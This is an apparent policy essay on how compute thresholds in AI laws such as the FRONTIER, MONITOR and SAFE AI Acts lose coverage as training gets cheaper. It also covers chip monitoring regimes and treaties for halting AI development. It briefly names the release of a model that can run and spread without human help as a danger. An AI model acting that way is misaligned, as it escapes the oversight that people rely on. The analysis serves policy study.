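As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold. Suppose an ability takes C operations to train today, that this falls by a factor of r each year, and that the threshold T rises by a factor of m. Training the ability stays above the threshold for

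$$t = \frac{\ln (C/T)}{\ln r + \ln m} \text{ years}$$

If GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability really needs about 10^27 FLOP today, the thresholds cover it for this long:

| Threshold | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| A tenth of the largest run, which grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
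| A tenth of the largest run, which grows fivefold a year | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady and helps spot new dangers. It is the worst choice for tracking known dangers, because it stops covering them within about a year.

Lowering the threshold by formula, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, would keep the old dangers covered only until the threshold reached the amount of compute ordinary firms use. For the firm with 1,000 rented H100s, that would happen in about 3.9 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in 2.1 years if it fell tenfold. After that, no compute threshold could cover every run capable of producing Astra's hacking ability without also covering that firm's training.

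The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make it harder to lower the threshold when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to create a given danger. The July 2026 version requires a new Commerce Department official to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, taking advances in algorithms and hardware into account, but the official may only raise it.

### Rules for companies

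A company's spending is easier to define than the compute behind one of its models, and it doesn't rise just because chips get cheaper. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending to decide how much each developer has to do. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties, added to those of the tier above |
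|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

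These tests resolve most of Sacks's objection. A start-up that trained one model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report but wouldn't need an auditor. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

But the company tests apply only to developers already above 10^26, so they can exempt some of those developers from duties but can't cover one whose model is dangerous at 10^25. The bill's emergency power has the same limit. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if the model met the bill's definition of a "frontier model." The revenue test would also keep a laboratory that had spent $2 billion on research in the lowest tier if it had nothing to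 sell.

Revenue and spending are also poor guides to the risk from cheap copies of a dangerous model, because a small company that released one for download could do as much harm as a large company. Rules based on revenue or spending are therefore best suited to risks that come with a company's size, such as a laboratory using many copies of its own unreleased model to automate research.

Regulators could also find the largest developers by setting a threshold on hardware. The revoked executive order also required reports on any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, and a bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same figure to define a "covered data center". About 100,000 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Such a threshold would cover frontier training sites, but also large data centres used only to serve customers or choose advertisements.

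### Testing models directly

The two newest American bills rely more on examining models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports.

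Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let CAISI, the government testing centre, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

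Both bills still need a way to decide which developers must submit their models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses the term "frontier artificial intelligence" but gives no compute figure. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous development. Unless the regulator tests every model, it needs an easily checked sign of danger to choose which ones to test.

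A benchmark score is available later than a compute figure, but it is a more direct measure of how dangerous a model is. A regulator could require full safety tests for any model that matched the previous year's best on public benchmarks, a rule that would have covered DeepSeek-V3.2. But a developer could avoid the tests by keeping its scores low or not publishing them, and a good score on general benchmarks may be a poor guide to a model's abilities in biology. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to decide what result should count as too dangerous.

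The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 5-fold at the slower of the two rates above and about 32-fold at the faster one.

### Counting other uses of compute

Some models fall below a threshold because the law leaves out part of the compute used to make them. An essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter lists what the usual count omits. The revoked order counted the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to generate synthetic data for it, which the EU does count. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Neither rule counts the separate "reward models" that developers train to grade answers during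 reinforcement learning.

Some operations also add more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, and that using the same amount for further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers, which uses compute that training totals don't include. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight than pre-training, but nobody knows what the weights should be, and they would change with each new method.

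Counting the compute used to train a model's base and teacher would also put more ordinary models over the threshold. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, a job that one H100 could finish in three weeks. Adding Alibaba's pre-training and the training of R1 brings the total to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the way to the European threshold. If the teacher had been GPT-6 Astra, every model distilled from it would exceed 10^26 FLOP, including a retailer's customer-service model. New York's original rule avoided this by covering a distilled model only if making it cost more than $5 million. But it would also have excluded cheaper distilled models, some of which may be dangerous.

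So a fuller count of computing power can't replace testing. It mostly helps with large developers that move work out of the main training run, for instance by using a large unreleased model to train the smaller ones they sell.

### Whether governments could still stop training later

Laws so far mostly use thresholds to decide who has to report or test. A treaty to halt AI development would need a threshold that nobody may cross. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks how long governments will be able to enforce one.

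One possible regime would ban training above a set amount of compute and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that weakens the threshold, and let rival states check all of these measures. Businesses could continue to run existing models. The regime works only if training a dangerous model requires a cluster big enough to monitor.

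Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such restraint unworkable or politically impossible. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued progress in training methods and new training approaches that need far less compute or gain more from running longer. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can run and spread without human help. He rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and rival states refusing inspections as reversible.

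Nobody can say when it will be too late, so Barnett wants governments to prepare now. He recommends chips that work only if they report their location, and export controls that keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspection. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers to cloud services. He describes the present cost of these measures as relatively small.

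That is easier to accept for the measures aimed at chipmakers than for the limit on small buyers. A threshold should not restrict users such as hospitals or banks that keep their own chips so that private data stays on their premises. Steering them to the cloud would also strengthen the few companies that own large data centres.

The downsides would be much greater if governments ever used the option. Barnett accepts that states might have to switch chips off altogether if they didn't trust the monitoring, losing the benefits of even safe models. He also accepts that enforcement could, in an extreme case, mean military force. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate harm, but people who consider a catastrophe unlikely will disagree.

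Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad. It includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one, or that somebody could modify to do so. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that some models may be close to meeting this definition. If some already do, it is too late to prevent such models from being trained, and governments would need to monitor small clusters, which he considers much harder. And since he recommends acting before clear evidence arrives, his argument would have applied equally well several years ago, so it gives a government little help in deciding when the drawbacks of acting are justified.

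Much of the effect would come from the restrictions on research. If they slowed software progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about seven years, instead of two to four, before the firm with 1,000 rented H100s could train a model like Astra.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI together, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster either could advance in secret. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The other side then has less time to respond, and deterring a breach takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement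 is never worthwhile.

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, while recent chip sales suggest that it doubles every nine. Slower growth would give an agreement more time. A treaty could go further and cap the number of chips each country installs, but businesses would then have to compete for a fixed supply of computing power to run permitted models.
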